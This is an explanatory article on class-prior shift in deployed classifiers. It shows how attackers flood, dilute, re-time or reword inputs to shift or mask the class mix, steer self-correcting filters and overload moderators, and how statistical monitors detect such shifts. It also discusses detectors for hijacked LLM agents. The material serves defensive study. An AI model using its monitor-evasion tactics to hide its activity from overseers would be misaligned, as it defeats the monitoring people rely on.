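# Class-shift detection in deployed classifiers: how adversaries change the mix of inputs, how monitors detect it, and how to test the monitors

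## What a class shift is and what it does to a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as harmful or harmless for a message, or pneumonia or no pneumonia for an X-ray. A class shift is a change in the mix of true classes among the inputs after the classifier goes into service, while the inputs within each class look the same as before. An epidemic can cause one, as can a person who deliberately sends more inputs of one class. Class shifts matter because some figures that people quote as properties of a classifier, especially the share of its alerts that are correct, depend on the mix. Operators therefore run monitors that check the classifier's inputs or outputs and raise an alarm when the mix seems to have changed.

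*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduces the problem with an invented clinic. In August, the clinic trains a model on X-rays of patients, 0.1% of whom have pneumonia. For months the model predicts pneumonia in about 0.1% of new patients, but in January it predicts pneumonia in 5%. The model hasn't changed, so the patients must have, and the clinic wants to know the real rate of pneumonia and whether the model is still accurate.

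### Class shift and its neighbours

If x is an input and y is its true class, then p(y) gives the proportions of the classes, and p(x|y) is the distribution of inputs within a class, or what members of that class look like. In a class shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays fixed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) lists other names for this, including prior probability shift, label shift, target shift, class-prior change and global drift.

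In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the probability of each class given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. In concept shift, the definition of the label changes. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of diagnostic criteria for mental illness, where the same symptoms may lead to a different diagnosis after a revision. A class can also appear that was not in the training data, as when a car with a sign reader for European roads encounters a Chinese traffic sign. Lipton and colleagues assume this does not happen, because their method needs training examples from every class. The term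 "label shift" can be confusing here, because Hodge and colleagues illustrate it with a picture of a new class appearing, although they give the usual formula.

Whether class shift or covariate shift better describes a system depends partly on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. Diseases cause symptoms, so during an outbreak the number of sick patients rises while the symptoms of each disease stay the same, and class shift is the natural assumption. Where the input causes the label, covariate shift is more natural. The data alone may not be enough to tell the two apart. According to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), doing so is impossible under that paper's assumptions, so someone has to know how the inputs come about.

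### A filter with fixed error rates

Suppose a messaging service handles 10,000 messages a day, of which 10% are truly harmful. That 10% is the base rate. A filter flags 90% of the harmful messages (its true positive rate) and, by mistake, 5% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). An average day gives these counts:

| True class | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
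| Harmless | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| All messages | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

A table like this, which compares true classes with predicted ones, is called a confusion matrix. It is often more useful when it shows rates within each true class, which here are 90% and 10% in the harmful row and 5% and 95% in the harmless row.

A class shift changes the counts but not those rates. The filter's output depends only on a message's text, so if harmful messages read as they did before, the filter catches 90% of them whether 100 arrive or 2,000. Lipton and colleagues prove this as a short lemma, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) relies on the same fact to adapt image classifiers to new class proportions.

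The flag rate, the share of all messages that the filter flags, follows directly. With b for the base rate,

flag rate = 0.90 × b + 0.05 × (1 − b) = 0.05 + 0.85 × b.

At a base rate of 10%, this gives a flag rate of 13.5%, or the 1,350 flags in the table. The flag rate changes linearly with the base rate, and the slope is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) makes this point about acceptance rates in general. Each additional percentage point of harmful messages adds 85 flags a day. With a poor filter that flagged 60% of harmful and 40% of harmless messages, it would add only 20, so the flag rate would be a much weaker signal of a change in the mix.

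### Precision depends on the base rate

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are truly harmful. On the average day it is 900 out of 1,350, or 67%. In general,

precision = 0.90 × b / (0.90 × b + 0.05 × (1 − b)),

and this is no straight line. The same filter, with the same two rates, gives the following results as the base rate varies:

| Base rate | Flag rate | Precision | Harmful messages missed per day | Overall error |
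|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.85% | 15% | 10 | 5.05% |
| 5% | 9.25% | 49% | 50 | 5.25% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% | 100 | 5.5% |
| 20% | 22% | 82% | 200 | 6.0% |

At a base rate of 1%, 9,900 of 10,000 messages are harmless, and the filter wrongly flags 5% of them, or 495. It correctly flags 90 of the 100 harmful messages. About six in every seven flagged messages are therefore harmless, and a moderator reviewing them might well conclude that the filter had broken.

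Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) measured the effect on real data in *Prevalence Determines Precision*. They used one detector to find the times of official economic announcements from the prices of a stock-index future, and checked each detection against the official record. Precision was 100% in a pool of candidate times that were all real announcements, 91% in a pool where 82% were real, and 18% in a pool where about 10% were real. The formula predicted 17.7% for the third pool, whereas averaging the precision of the first two would have given 95.5%. However, Huang and colleagues put each pool's own true positive rate into the formula, and those rates differed between pools. Their result is therefore stronger evidence for the arithmetic than for the assumption that error rates stay the same from one pool to the next.

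Developers often test detectors on data with a far higher share of positives than the detectors will meet in service. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for signs that an attacker has taken over an AI agent. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. They then trained their own detectors, one of which reached an AUROC of 0.879, the probability that it scores a random attack above a random harmless session (0.5 is chance). With attacks at 2% of sessions, its precision was 0.076, or roughly twelve false alerts for each true one. They assumed the 2% rate and applied it to synthetic benchmark data, and nobody has observed it in a live system, but the low precision arises through the same mechanism as in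 the table above.

When positives are rare, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate. If the message filter flagged 0.5% of harmless messages instead of 5%, its precision at a base rate of 1% would rise from 15% to 65%. This effect can reverse the ranking of two detectors. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors for AI-generated images, including an ensemble whose false positive rate was 9.4 times that of one single detector. At an assumed base rate of 1% synthetic images, the single detector had a precision of 0.57 and the ensemble 0.13.

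The probability that a given message is harmful also depends on the base rate. Sipka and colleagues describe the correction, which is to multiply each class's probability by the ratio of its new proportion to its old one, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. A message with a 50% chance of being harmful at a base rate of 10% has a 69% chance at a base rate of 20% and an 8% chance at 1%. A filter that keeps its old scores and threshold will therefore be too lenient at 20% and too strict at 1%.

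All of this assumes that the two error rates stay fixed, and González and colleagues stress that a change in p(y) does not guarantee this. Suppose the 1,000 harmful messages consist of 800 threats, of which the filter catches 95%, and 200 scams, of which it catches 70%, so that it catches 90% overall. Now let the scams alone rise to 1,200 while the daily total stays at 10,000. The base rate doubles to 20%, as in the last row of the table, but scams now make up 60% of the harmful messages, so the filter catches only 80% of the harmful class. It misses 400 harmful messages instead of the 200 in the table, and the flag rate is 20% instead of the 22% the formula predicts. The mix within the harmless class can change too. Abbasi and colleagues found that the precision of 0.076 moved between 0.039 and 0.117 when they varied only the share of hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that are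 difficult to tell from attacks.

### Why accuracy hides the change

Overall error, the share of all messages that the filter gets wrong, barely changes. On the average day the filter misses 100 harmful messages and flags 450 harmless ones, for a total of 550 mistakes, or 5.5%. When the base rate doubles, it misses 200 and wrongly flags 400, for a total of 600, or 6.0%. Few people would investigate such a small increase, even though twice as many harmful messages reach their recipients.

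This is because overall error is an average of the two error rates, weighted by the class proportions. At base rate b it equals 0.10 × b + 0.05 × (1 − b), so its slope is the difference between the two rates, here only 0.05. If the filter missed 5% of harmful messages and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones, its error would be 5% at any base rate. Accuracy can also mislead about which filter is better. At a base rate of 1%, a filter that flags nothing has an error of 1%, while the real filter has an error of 5.05%.

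Precision is more sensitive, but it improves when harmful messages become more common. When they double, precision rises from 67% to 82%, so a team that judged the filter by how often its flags were right would see an improvement.

### Monitoring without true labels

Measuring accuracy or precision requires the true classes of messages, and an operator seldom has them in time. According to the textbook chapter, nobody sees the labels of real-world examples without investing in a complex system for real-time annotation. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) adds that in medicine, labels may be expensive or need a person's judgement, and that when a model predicts a future event, such as a patient's death within 14 days, the label does not yet exist. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*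 (Solozobov, 2026) puts the wait for labels in finance at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit.

Delayed labels can make a label-based alarm useless. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulated mental-health classifier with an alarm that fires when precision drops by more than 5%. With instant labels, the alarm fired soon after the decline began. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it did not fire before the simulation ended.

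What remains is the inputs and the classifier's own predictions, both available at once. The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) notes the price: methods that compare distributions need no labels, but a change they detect may have no effect on performance. For the message filter the simplest such quantity is the flag rate, which climbs from 13.5% to 22% when the base rate doubles. (Working back from the flag rate to the base rate is a separate problem.)

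### When a change in the flag rate counts as an alarm

The flag rate fluctuates from day to day even when nothing has changed, so a monitor needs a rule for how much movement to ignore. Lipton and colleagues treat detection as a statistical test. The test assumes that the class proportions have not changed, and the monitor raises an alarm when the data would be surprising under that assumption.

The monitor first needs a reference sample, which is data from a period that the operator accepts as normal. Thirty ordinary days supply 300,000 messages, of which about 40,500 (13.5%) are flagged. The monitor compares this sample with a window, the block of recent messages that it examines together. In this example, the window is one day, or 10,000 messages. If messages arrive independently, the number of flags in a normal window has a mean of about 1,350 and a standard deviation of about 34. Suppose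 the monitor raises an alarm when a day has fewer than 1,283 or more than 1,417 flags, about two standard deviations from the mean.

About 5% of normal days will fall outside those limits by chance. At one window a day, this false alarm rate means about 18 false alarms a year. A false alarm is the monitor's mistake about the whole stream, unlike the filter's false positives, which are mistakes about single messages.

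The 5% figure holds only if messages are independent, and real messages often come in clumps, for instance when one sender posts hundreds of near-copies. If clumping doubled the standard deviation, the same limits would produce an alarm on nearly a third of normal days. Nguyen and colleagues set their limit from the reference data instead of a formula. They draw many samples from held-out normal data, compute the monitored quantity on each, and place the limit so that only a chosen share of the samples exceeds it. But they draw inputs one at a time, which breaks up any clumps. For the message filter, it would be safer to set the limit from the flag counts of whole past days.

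Power is the probability that the monitor raises an alarm when a shift of a given size has occurred. Under the two-sided rule above, and again assuming independent messages, the power on a given day is about 24% for a rise in the base rate from 10% to 10.5%, about 70% for a rise to 11%, and over 99% for a rise to 12%. Reducing the window to 1,000 messages, with the same false alarm rate, lowers the power against the rise to 11% to about 12%. With the original window, widening the limits to three standard deviations reduces false alarms to about one a year but lowers the power against the same rise from 70% to 31%.

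## How an adversary changes the mix of inputs

The share of harmful messages can rise on its own, for instance during an election, but an adversary can also change it on purpose. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) proposed a model of attacks on classifiers that includes changing the class mix. Biggio and colleagues had spam filters, biometric log-ins and network intrusion detectors in mind, and their model fits the message filter without changes.

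### The parts of an attack

The model starts from the split in the previous section, p(x, y) = p(y) × p(x|y), and adds a yes-or-no variable A that records whether the attacker has manipulated an input. The full distribution is then

p(x, y, A) = p(y) × p(A|y) × p(x|y, A).

An attacker can change each of the three factors. The first, p(y), gives the class proportions. The second, p(A|y), is the share of each class that the attacker has manipulated. The third describes what manipulated inputs look like. Inputs that the attacker doesn't manipulate keep the distribution they had before the attack.

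A pure class shift in the message filter's inputs raises p(harmful) from 0.10 to, say, 0.20 and leaves p(A = yes|y) at zero for both classes. The filter's error rates stay fixed, so the arithmetic of the previous section applies. A spammer who rewords messages to get past the filter leaves p(y) unchanged but raises p(A = yes|harmful), which lowers the true positive rate. An attacker can also do both.

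In the model, the choice among these options depends on what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Biggio and colleagues list three possible aims, taken from earlier work: making the classifier accept malicious inputs (an integrity violation), making the system unusable for legitimate users (an availability violation), and extracting confidential information (a privacy violation). The attack can target a few inputs or be indiscriminate. Their list of the attacker's capabilities includes whether, and how much, the attack can affect the class proportions.

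They made little use of that last item. All three of their worked examples leave the class proportions of the test data unchanged, and only the intrusion-detection example changes a class proportion in the training data. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014), a related chapter that summarises the same model, may explain why. It describes attacks that disrupt a classifier in service without touching its training as possible in some applications but "not currently considered to be of interest".

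### What it costs to change the true mix

Suppose an attacker wants to raise the base rate of harmful messages in the message filter's inputs from 10% to 20%. The attacker would have to add 1,250 harmful messages, making 2,250 out of 11,250. Adding 1,000 would raise the rate to only 18% (2,000 out of 11,000), because the added messages also increase the total. With 1,250 added, the filter flags 2,025 harmful messages and the usual 450 harmless ones, so the day's flags rise from 1,350 to 2,475.

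An attacker needs eight times as many messages to halve the base rate as to double it. To reduce the 1,000 harmful messages from 10% of the total to 5%, the attacker has to add 10,000 harmless ones, as many messages as the service normally handles in a day. The filter wrongly flags 500 of the added messages, which raises total flags from 1,350 to 1,850 and lowers precision from 67% to 49%.

In general, to raise the base rate of N daily messages from b to b′, an adversary must add N × (b′ − b) / (1 − b′) harmful messages. Lowering it to b′ takes N × (b / b′ − 1) harmless messages. Dilution to 1% would take 90,000, because harmless messages are already the large majority and adding more changes the shares slowly. However, harmless messages break no rules and the filter passes 95% of them, whereas an adversary who sends 1,250 harmful messages may lose many accounts.

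Dilution can also make a monitor's output misleading, because it raises the number of flags (from 1,350 to 1,850) while lowering the flag rate (from 13.5% to 9.25%). An operator who watches only the daily count would conclude that harmful messages had become more common. The total number of messages reveals the attack because it doubles, whereas the harmful flood increases traffic by only 12.5%, which could be mistaken for a busy day.

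An attacker who already sends a large part of the harmful messages can lower the base rate by withholding some of them. If 1,000 of 10,000 daily messages are harmful, withholding 526 cuts the base rate from 10% to 5%, while total traffic drops by only about 5%. Doubling the base rate by removing harmless messages is much harder, because the attacker would have to stop 5,000 of the 9,000, most of which other people send.

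Re-timing changes the mix without changing how much anyone sends in the long run. Suppose an attacker who normally sends 500 of the 1,000 harmful messages a day sends none on Monday and 1,000 on Tuesday. The base rate is 5.3% on Monday and 14.3% on Tuesday, but 10% over the two days. A monitor with a one-day window registers two large shifts, while one whose window covers both days registers none.

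### Changing only the predicted mix

The operator sees the classes the filter assigns, and an attacker can change those while the true share of harmful messages stays at 10%. If the attacker rewords 472 harmful messages so that the filter passes all of them, 925 flags remain and the flag rate is 9.25%, the same as if the base rate had halved. If the attacker instead makes the filter flag 895 harmless messages, the flag rate rises to 22%, as if the base rate had doubled.

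| Attacker's action | True base rate | Flag rate | Flags per day | Precision | Harmful messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 13.5% | 1,350 | 67% | 100 |
| Add 1,250 harmful | 20% | 22% | 2,475 | 82% | 225 |
| Alter 895 harmless so that the filter flags them | 10% | 22% | 2,200 | 41% | 100 |
| Add 10,000 harmless | 5% | 9.25% | 1,850 | 49% | 100 |
| Withhold 526 harmful | 5% | 9.25% | 877 | 49% | 47 |
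| Alter 472 harmful so that the filter passes them | 10% | 9.25% | 925 | 51% | 525 |

Three rows have a flag rate of 9.25%, but the number of harmful messages that reach their recipients is lower than usual in one, the same as usual in another, and more than five times the usual in the third. An alarm on the flag rate is therefore a reason for an operator to investigate, but it gives very little information about what has happened.

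Altering messages requires no additional traffic, but the attacker has to control the messages and know, or find out by trial, what the filter reacts to. Biggio and colleagues tested the extreme case on spam filters, with an attacker who knew the filter completely and could change a limited number of words in every spam email. Their measure of detection, which counted only settings with a false positive rate of at most 10%, fell to zero once the limit reached somewhere between 30 and 50 words. An attacker who knew less about the filter would presumably need more changes or get fewer messages through.

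### Overloading reviewers and hiding one message

Moderators have to review what the filter flags, and their capacity is limited. Suppose they can review 1,500 messages a day, which normally covers all 1,350 flags. Under the flood of 1,250 harmful messages, their backlog grows by 975 messages each day that the flood continues. In the attack model, this is an availability violation. Biggio, Corona and colleagues describe a version in which the attacker maximises classification errors until false alarms bring the service to a halt.

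Harmful messages do this most efficiently, since each one adds 0.9 flags on average, while a harmless one adds 0.05. An attacker would need 22,500 ordinary harmless messages to produce the same 1,125 additional flags. The attacker could instead write harmless messages that look harmful. If the filter flagged half of these, 2,250 would be enough, and none would break a content rule. But these messages differ from the usual harmless ones, so the attack changes p(x|y) as well as p(y) and raises the filter's false positive rate.

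An attacker can also use the same flood to get one particular message through. In mail bombing, similarly, an attacker fills someone's inbox with junk so that they overlook one email that matters, such as a warning from their bank. If the message filter's moderators pick flagged messages at random, and any they don't reach are delivered, then on a normal day they stop a given harmful message with a probability of 90%, the filter's true positive rate. During the flood, they reach only 1,500 of the 2,475 flagged messages, and the probability drops to 55%. If the attacker sends the 10,000 harmless messages instead, it drops to 73%. Sorting the queue by score would not necessarily help, because if the flood consists of blatant threats, a borderline message goes to the back of the queue, where moderators are less likely to reach it.

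### Steering a filter that corrects itself

Some classifiers adjust to a new mix automatically, and this gives an attacker another reason to change it. The prior correction of Sipka and colleagues from the previous section is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p), and for two classes

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds),

where the prior odds are those of the base rate.

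Suppose the filter scores a message at 0.60, or odds of 1.5, and flags it because the threshold is 0.50. Dilution then lowers the base rate from 10% to 5%. The prior odds fall from 1/9 to 1/19, so the correction multiplies the message's odds by 9/19. The new odds are 0.71, or a probability of 0.42, and the filter lets the message through even though its text, sender and recipient are the same.

At a base rate of 5%, the corrected filter passes every message with an original score below 0.68. An attacker can calculate how much harmless traffic to add to get a particular message through, because the harmless traffic must grow by a factor equal to the message's odds. A message that scores 0.60 has odds of 1.5, so harmless traffic must grow from 9,000 to 13,500 messages, an increase of 4,500. A message that scores 0.90 has odds of 9 and would need 72,000 additional messages, so the attack is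 practical only for borderline messages.

The correction works as intended. If 95% of messages are harmless, a random message that scores 0.60 is probably harmless, and passing it reduces the total number of mistakes. But the attacker sent the additional harmless messages, so they are not evidence about whether anyone else's messages are harmless. The service still receives 1,000 harmful messages a day, and more of them get through because the test for flagging is stricter. An operator who knew which accounts sent the flood would exclude them before estimating the base rate.

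The easier flood makes the filter stricter instead. With 1,250 harmful messages, the base rate rises to 20%, the correction multiplies the odds by 2.25, and the filter flags everything with an original score above 0.31. It then blocks messages from legitimate users.

An automatic system has to estimate the new base rate from the stream, and the usual estimates assume that p(x|y) has not changed. An attacker who rewords 472 messages breaks that assumption. The flag rate falls to 9.25%, and the system estimates a base rate of 5% and relaxes its test, although the true rate is still 10%. The rewording therefore helps the reworded messages get through, and the relaxed test also lets through borderline messages that nobody reworded.

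Researchers continue to develop fast corrections of this kind. *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (2021) gives a general framework for continually adjusting a classifier as the mix changes. Zhang and Batista (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, update the estimated mix after every input and adjust each score accordingly. On standard image datasets with simulated shifts, their method estimated the mix better than earlier likelihood-based methods. However, their derivation assumes a fixed p(x|y), and every input an attacker sends also updates the estimate. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) proposes estimates that tolerate some contamination of the data, but leaves adversarial contamination, which is stronger, to future work.

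Other systems go further and use test-time adaptation, retraining themselves while deployed with their own predictions in place of true labels. According to *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), an attacker who controls 5% of a batch of images can change the model's predictions on other people's images in the same batch. Targeted attacks succeeded more than 92% of the time on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with artificial noise, blur and similar defects. This shows that a few specially crafted inputs can steer such a system, but it is little evidence about the effect of changing the class mix.

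*Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Amar and Lindenbaum, 2026) tests a self-updating image classifier on a simulated stream in which 50 of the 1,000 classes made up about 84% of the images. A different 50 dominated each time the type of image defect changed. When the classifier adapted quickly, it collapsed in two of three runs, and the average error across all three was 86.8%. The paper's remedy rebalances recent predictions towards a fixed class mix before the classifier learns from them. With the remedy, the error was 48.1% and no run collapsed. When the classifier adapted slowly, it was stable without the remedy, with an error of 47.5%, and did slightly worse with it, at 49.1%. The experiment had no attacker, but anyone who can send enough images of a few classes could produce a similar stream, and slow updating looks like a simple precaution.

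### Choosing the predicted mix

An attacker who alters inputs may want to control how the resulting misclassifications change the mix of predicted classes. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions*, found that common attacks on a speech classifier changed its predicted class mix considerably, and that different attacks often produced similar changes, which a defender could use as a warning sign. They then showed how an attacker can choose the mix instead.

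The method builds on any existing attack that can push an input into a chosen class. For each input the attacker picks the target class at random, with probabilities from a transition matrix T. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that an input of class i ends up in class j, so each row adds up to one, and the diagonal contains the inputs that the attacker leaves in their own class. If P(Y) is the mix that the classifier predicts without an attack, written as a row of proportions, the matrix has to satisfy

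P(Y) T = target mix.

Many matrices produce the target mix. Vadillo and colleagues choose among them with a linear programme, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which standard software can solve. It minimises the sum of the diagonal, so that as many inputs as possible end up in the wrong class while the overall mix still matches the target.

With the message filter the programme is small enough to solve by hand. The filter normally flags 13.5% of messages and passes 86.5%. Suppose the attacker wants it to flag 22%, so that the base rate appears to have doubled. The solution has nothing on the diagonal for flagged messages, which means that the attacker gets all 1,350 of them passed, and it moves 25.4% of the normally passed messages, or 2,200, into the flagged class. The moderators then spend the day on messages that the filter would ordinarily have let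 through. (With a target of 13.5% the flag rate would not move at all, a problem for a later section.)

In practice, an attacker who keeps the changes to each input too small for people to notice cannot push every input into every class. The method then sets the probabilities of the unreachable classes to zero and rescales the others, which moves the result away from the target. Vadillo and colleagues compare four versions of the programme, which differ mainly in how they account for unreachable classes. The simplest uses only the original mix. Two others use a sample of inputs to estimate how often each transition is possible. The most detailed records which set of classes each sampled input can reach, but its number of variables can grow exponentially with the number of classes.

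They tested all four versions on one-second recordings of spoken commands in twelve classes (ten words, silence and unknown). The original mix was uniform. They drew 100 target mixes at random, computed the matrices from 500 recordings per class, and applied them to another 500 per class. When they allowed a distortion of at least 0.05 on their scale, the three better versions produced mixes that differed from the target by less than 0.09 in every class and by about 0.03 on average. At a distortion of 0.05, the attacker could in principle fool the classifier on 87.5% of recordings. Two of the better versions fooled it on 87.2% and 87.3%, and the third, which came closest to the target mixes, fooled it on 79.7%. At a distortion of 0.001, no version could fool the classifier on more than about 11% of recordings.

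The attacker can therefore steer the mix while causing almost as many misclassifications, but the resulting mix is imprecise. With twelve classes the average share is 0.083, so an error of up to 0.09 in one class is large, although Vadillo and colleagues describe the similarity as very high. In a window of 10,000 inputs, a class with that share fluctuates by only about 0.003 by chance, so a monitor could easily detect an average error of 0.03 if it had the expected mix for comparison. The match was closer when the target was the original mix, which is the most important case for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. However, that mix was uniform, and the researchers leave highly imbalanced problems such as the message filter to future work.

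A larger limitation for a shared service is that the experiment lets the attacker alter every input. Suppose the attacker controls only 10% of the messages, and that these resemble the rest before any alteration. Flagged messages among the other 90% make up 12.15% of all messages, so the attacker can move the overall flag rate only between 12.15% and 22.15%. That range is wide enough to imitate a rise in harmful messages, but not a steep fall.

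### Training for the worst mix

An operator who cannot prevent a shift can try to build a classifier that copes with it. Since overall error weights each class by its share of the inputs, an attacker with no limits would send only the class that the classifier handles worst. For the message filter that means only harmful messages and an error of 10%. This is too pessimistic to plan for, and researchers usually consider only mixes within a certain distance of the normal one. A common measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

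KL(q, p) = sum over classes of q(y) × log(q(y) / p(y)),

which is zero when the new mix q equals the normal mix p and grows as they move apart. All mixes with a divergence of at most r form a ball of radius r around p. For this divergence, the mix in the ball with the highest error has the form

q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(error rate of class y / λ),

with λ set so that q lies on the edge of the ball. Classes with more errors gain weight, and the larger the ball, the more they gain.

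The mix with 20% harmful messages has a divergence of 0.044 from the normal mix (using natural logarithms). Among all mixes within that divergence, it has the highest overall error, 6.0% compared with 5.5% for the normal mix. But the lowest base rate within the same divergence is 2.4%, where precision is only 31%. Which mix is worst depends on the metric the operator cares about, and overall error is probably the wrong metric for a team of moderators.

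Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, trained an image classifier against the worst mix in such a ball. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A standard network's error on ImageNet averaged about 24% but was about 80% on some classes. Their algorithm alternates between improving the network on the current mix and shifting the mix towards the classes with the highest losses, with a penalty if the mix leaves the ball. They then measured each trained network's error under the worst mix within various distances.

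Compared with ordinary training, the error under the worst mix fell by about 8 percentage points at large distances on the training images, but by only about 2.5 points on images the network had not seen. The best radius for training was 0.1, and larger ones made training unstable. Zhang and colleagues could not explain why the benefit carried over so poorly to new images or why the radius used in training did not match the robustness they obtained. Training on one fixed bad mix from the start did not work, because the network then performed much worse on the easy classes.

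Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, adjust a trained classifier's outputs instead of retraining it. They multiply the output for each class by a weight, which they compute from a labelled validation set to perform well on the worst mix within a given radius of a chosen central mix. A radius of zero optimises accuracy on the central mix, and an unlimited radius optimises it on the worst class. An operator can change the radius later by computing new weights. They report that the method compares favourably with existing methods on standard benchmarks over a range of shifts.

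Mathematically, these weights are a prior correction that uses the pessimistic mix instead of the estimated one, but the operator fixes them before deployment, so a flood cannot change them. If the message filter permanently corrected its scores to a base rate of 20%, it would flag the message that scores 0.60 whatever the attacker added to the stream. It would also flag every message with an original score above 0.31 on normal days, so moderators would see more false flags, as in the harmful flood above.

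*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) derives error bounds in the shifted environment that are more favourable for robust methods than for ordinary training. The bounds apply to shifts in general, not specifically to changes in the class mix. None of these methods reduces the number of messages the attacker sends. In the flood of 1,250 harmful messages, a more robust filter would catch more and so give the moderators more to review.

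### A real flood

The figures above come from arithmetic, simulated shifts or simulated attacks, but Biggio, Corona and colleagues describe a real flood, the image spam of 2006 and 2007. Spammers hid their text from filters by putting it in attached images, which they sent in massive volumes. Filter designers responded with software that extracted the text and with signatures of known spam images. Spammers then defeated both by adding random noise to the images, and the designers turned to classifiers trained on visual features. Image spam later declined, though Biggio, Corona and colleagues consider the cause debatable. The defences may have worked, but images also took longer to generate and more bandwidth to send than text, which limited how many a spammer could send.

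In the attack model's terms, the spammers changed p(x|y) and, given the volumes, probably p(y) too. The chapter does not give the share of spam before or during the flood, so the size of any change in p(y) is unknown. TREC 2007, the email collection that Biggio and colleagues used for their spam experiment, contains 50,199 spam emails and 25,220 legitimate ones, so about two thirds of it is spam. These totals cover the whole collection and do not show how the mix changed during an attack.

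## Detecting a shift from a batch of predictions

A batch monitor applies a single test to each window. The flag count in the first section is the simplest such test. In general, the operator chooses a signal, a quantity the classifier produces for every input, and a statistic that measures how much the signal differs between the window and the reference sample.

### Choosing a signal and a test

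A monitor can look for a shift in a neural network's predicted classes, in the scores that determine those classes, or in the internal representation (a long list of numbers in the network's last layers) used to compute the scores. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared tests on signals like these.

Predicted classes call for Pearson's chi-squared test. The monitor puts the class counts of the window and of the reference sample in a table with two rows, works out the count E that each cell would have if both rows had the same mix, and computes

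X² = sum over cells of (O − E)² / E,

where O is the observed count. Suppose a window of 1,000 messages has 220 flags, and the reference sample has 40,500 flags in 300,000 messages. With a common mix the window would have about 135 flags, and X² comes to about 62. When nothing has changed, a two-class table exceeds 6.6 only 1% of the time, so the monitor raises an alarm. The limit grows with the number of classes. For twelve classes it is 24.7, so a change in a single class has to be larger to stand out.

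The test responds only when the number of inputs in some predicted class changes. If a spammer rewords messages so that their scores fall from 0.95 to 0.60, the filter still flags them and X² does not change.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test works on the scores and would notice the rewording. For every value z, it compares the share of scores up to z in the window with the same share in the reference sample, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two. In a pure class shift this gap has a simple form. If F₁ and F₀ are the cumulative distributions of the scores of harmful and harmless messages, a change in the base rate from b to b′ moves the share at z by

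(b′ − b) × (F₁(z) − F₀(z)).

At the filter's own threshold, the size of the second factor is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, or 0.85. When the base rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the gap at that threshold is 0.085, which equals the change in the flag rate. Another threshold may give a larger gap, but searching all thresholds also makes large gaps more likely by chance, so the KS limit has to be higher. With a 1% false alarm rate, a gap of 0.085 exceeds that limit once the window holds about 370 messages, while a two-sided test on the number of flags needs only about 110.

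A classifier with many classes produces one score per class. Rabanser and colleagues run a KS test on each score and apply the Bonferroni correction, a deliberately cautious method that divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole representations. It uses a kernel, a function that is 1 for two identical inputs and approaches 0 as they become less alike. The statistic is

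MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the reference sample − 2 × average similarity between the two.

To set the alarm threshold, the monitor pools the two samples, splits the pool at random many times, and recomputes MMD² for each split. It raises an alarm if the real split gives a larger value than nearly all the random ones. Under a pure class shift, MMD² equals (b′ − b)² times the MMD² between the harmful and harmless classes, so a given shift produces a larger MMD² when the representation separates the classes better. MMD also responds to a new topic or language, even if the base rate stays at 10%, so it is good for detecting changes in the inputs generally but poor for tracking the class mix.

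### From the flag rate to the base rate

An operator who gets an alarm will want to know the new base rate. Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), the method that Lipton and colleagues proposed for this, needs only the classifier's outputs. Since the rates within each true class stay fixed in a class shift,

predicted mix = confusion matrix × true mix,

where each column of the matrix holds the rates for one true class. For the message filter, with b as the base rate, the two rows are

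- flagged: 0.22 = 0.90 × b + 0.05 × (1 − b)
- passed: 0.78 = 0.10 × b + 0.95 × (1 − b)

Inverting the matrix gives the true mix. With two classes this is one division:

b = (flag rate − 0.05) / 0.85 = (0.22 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 20%.

In a window of 1,000 messages, a flag rate of 22% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Dividing by 0.85 gives a standard error of about 1.5 points for the base rate, so the base rate's 95% interval runs from roughly 17% to 23%.

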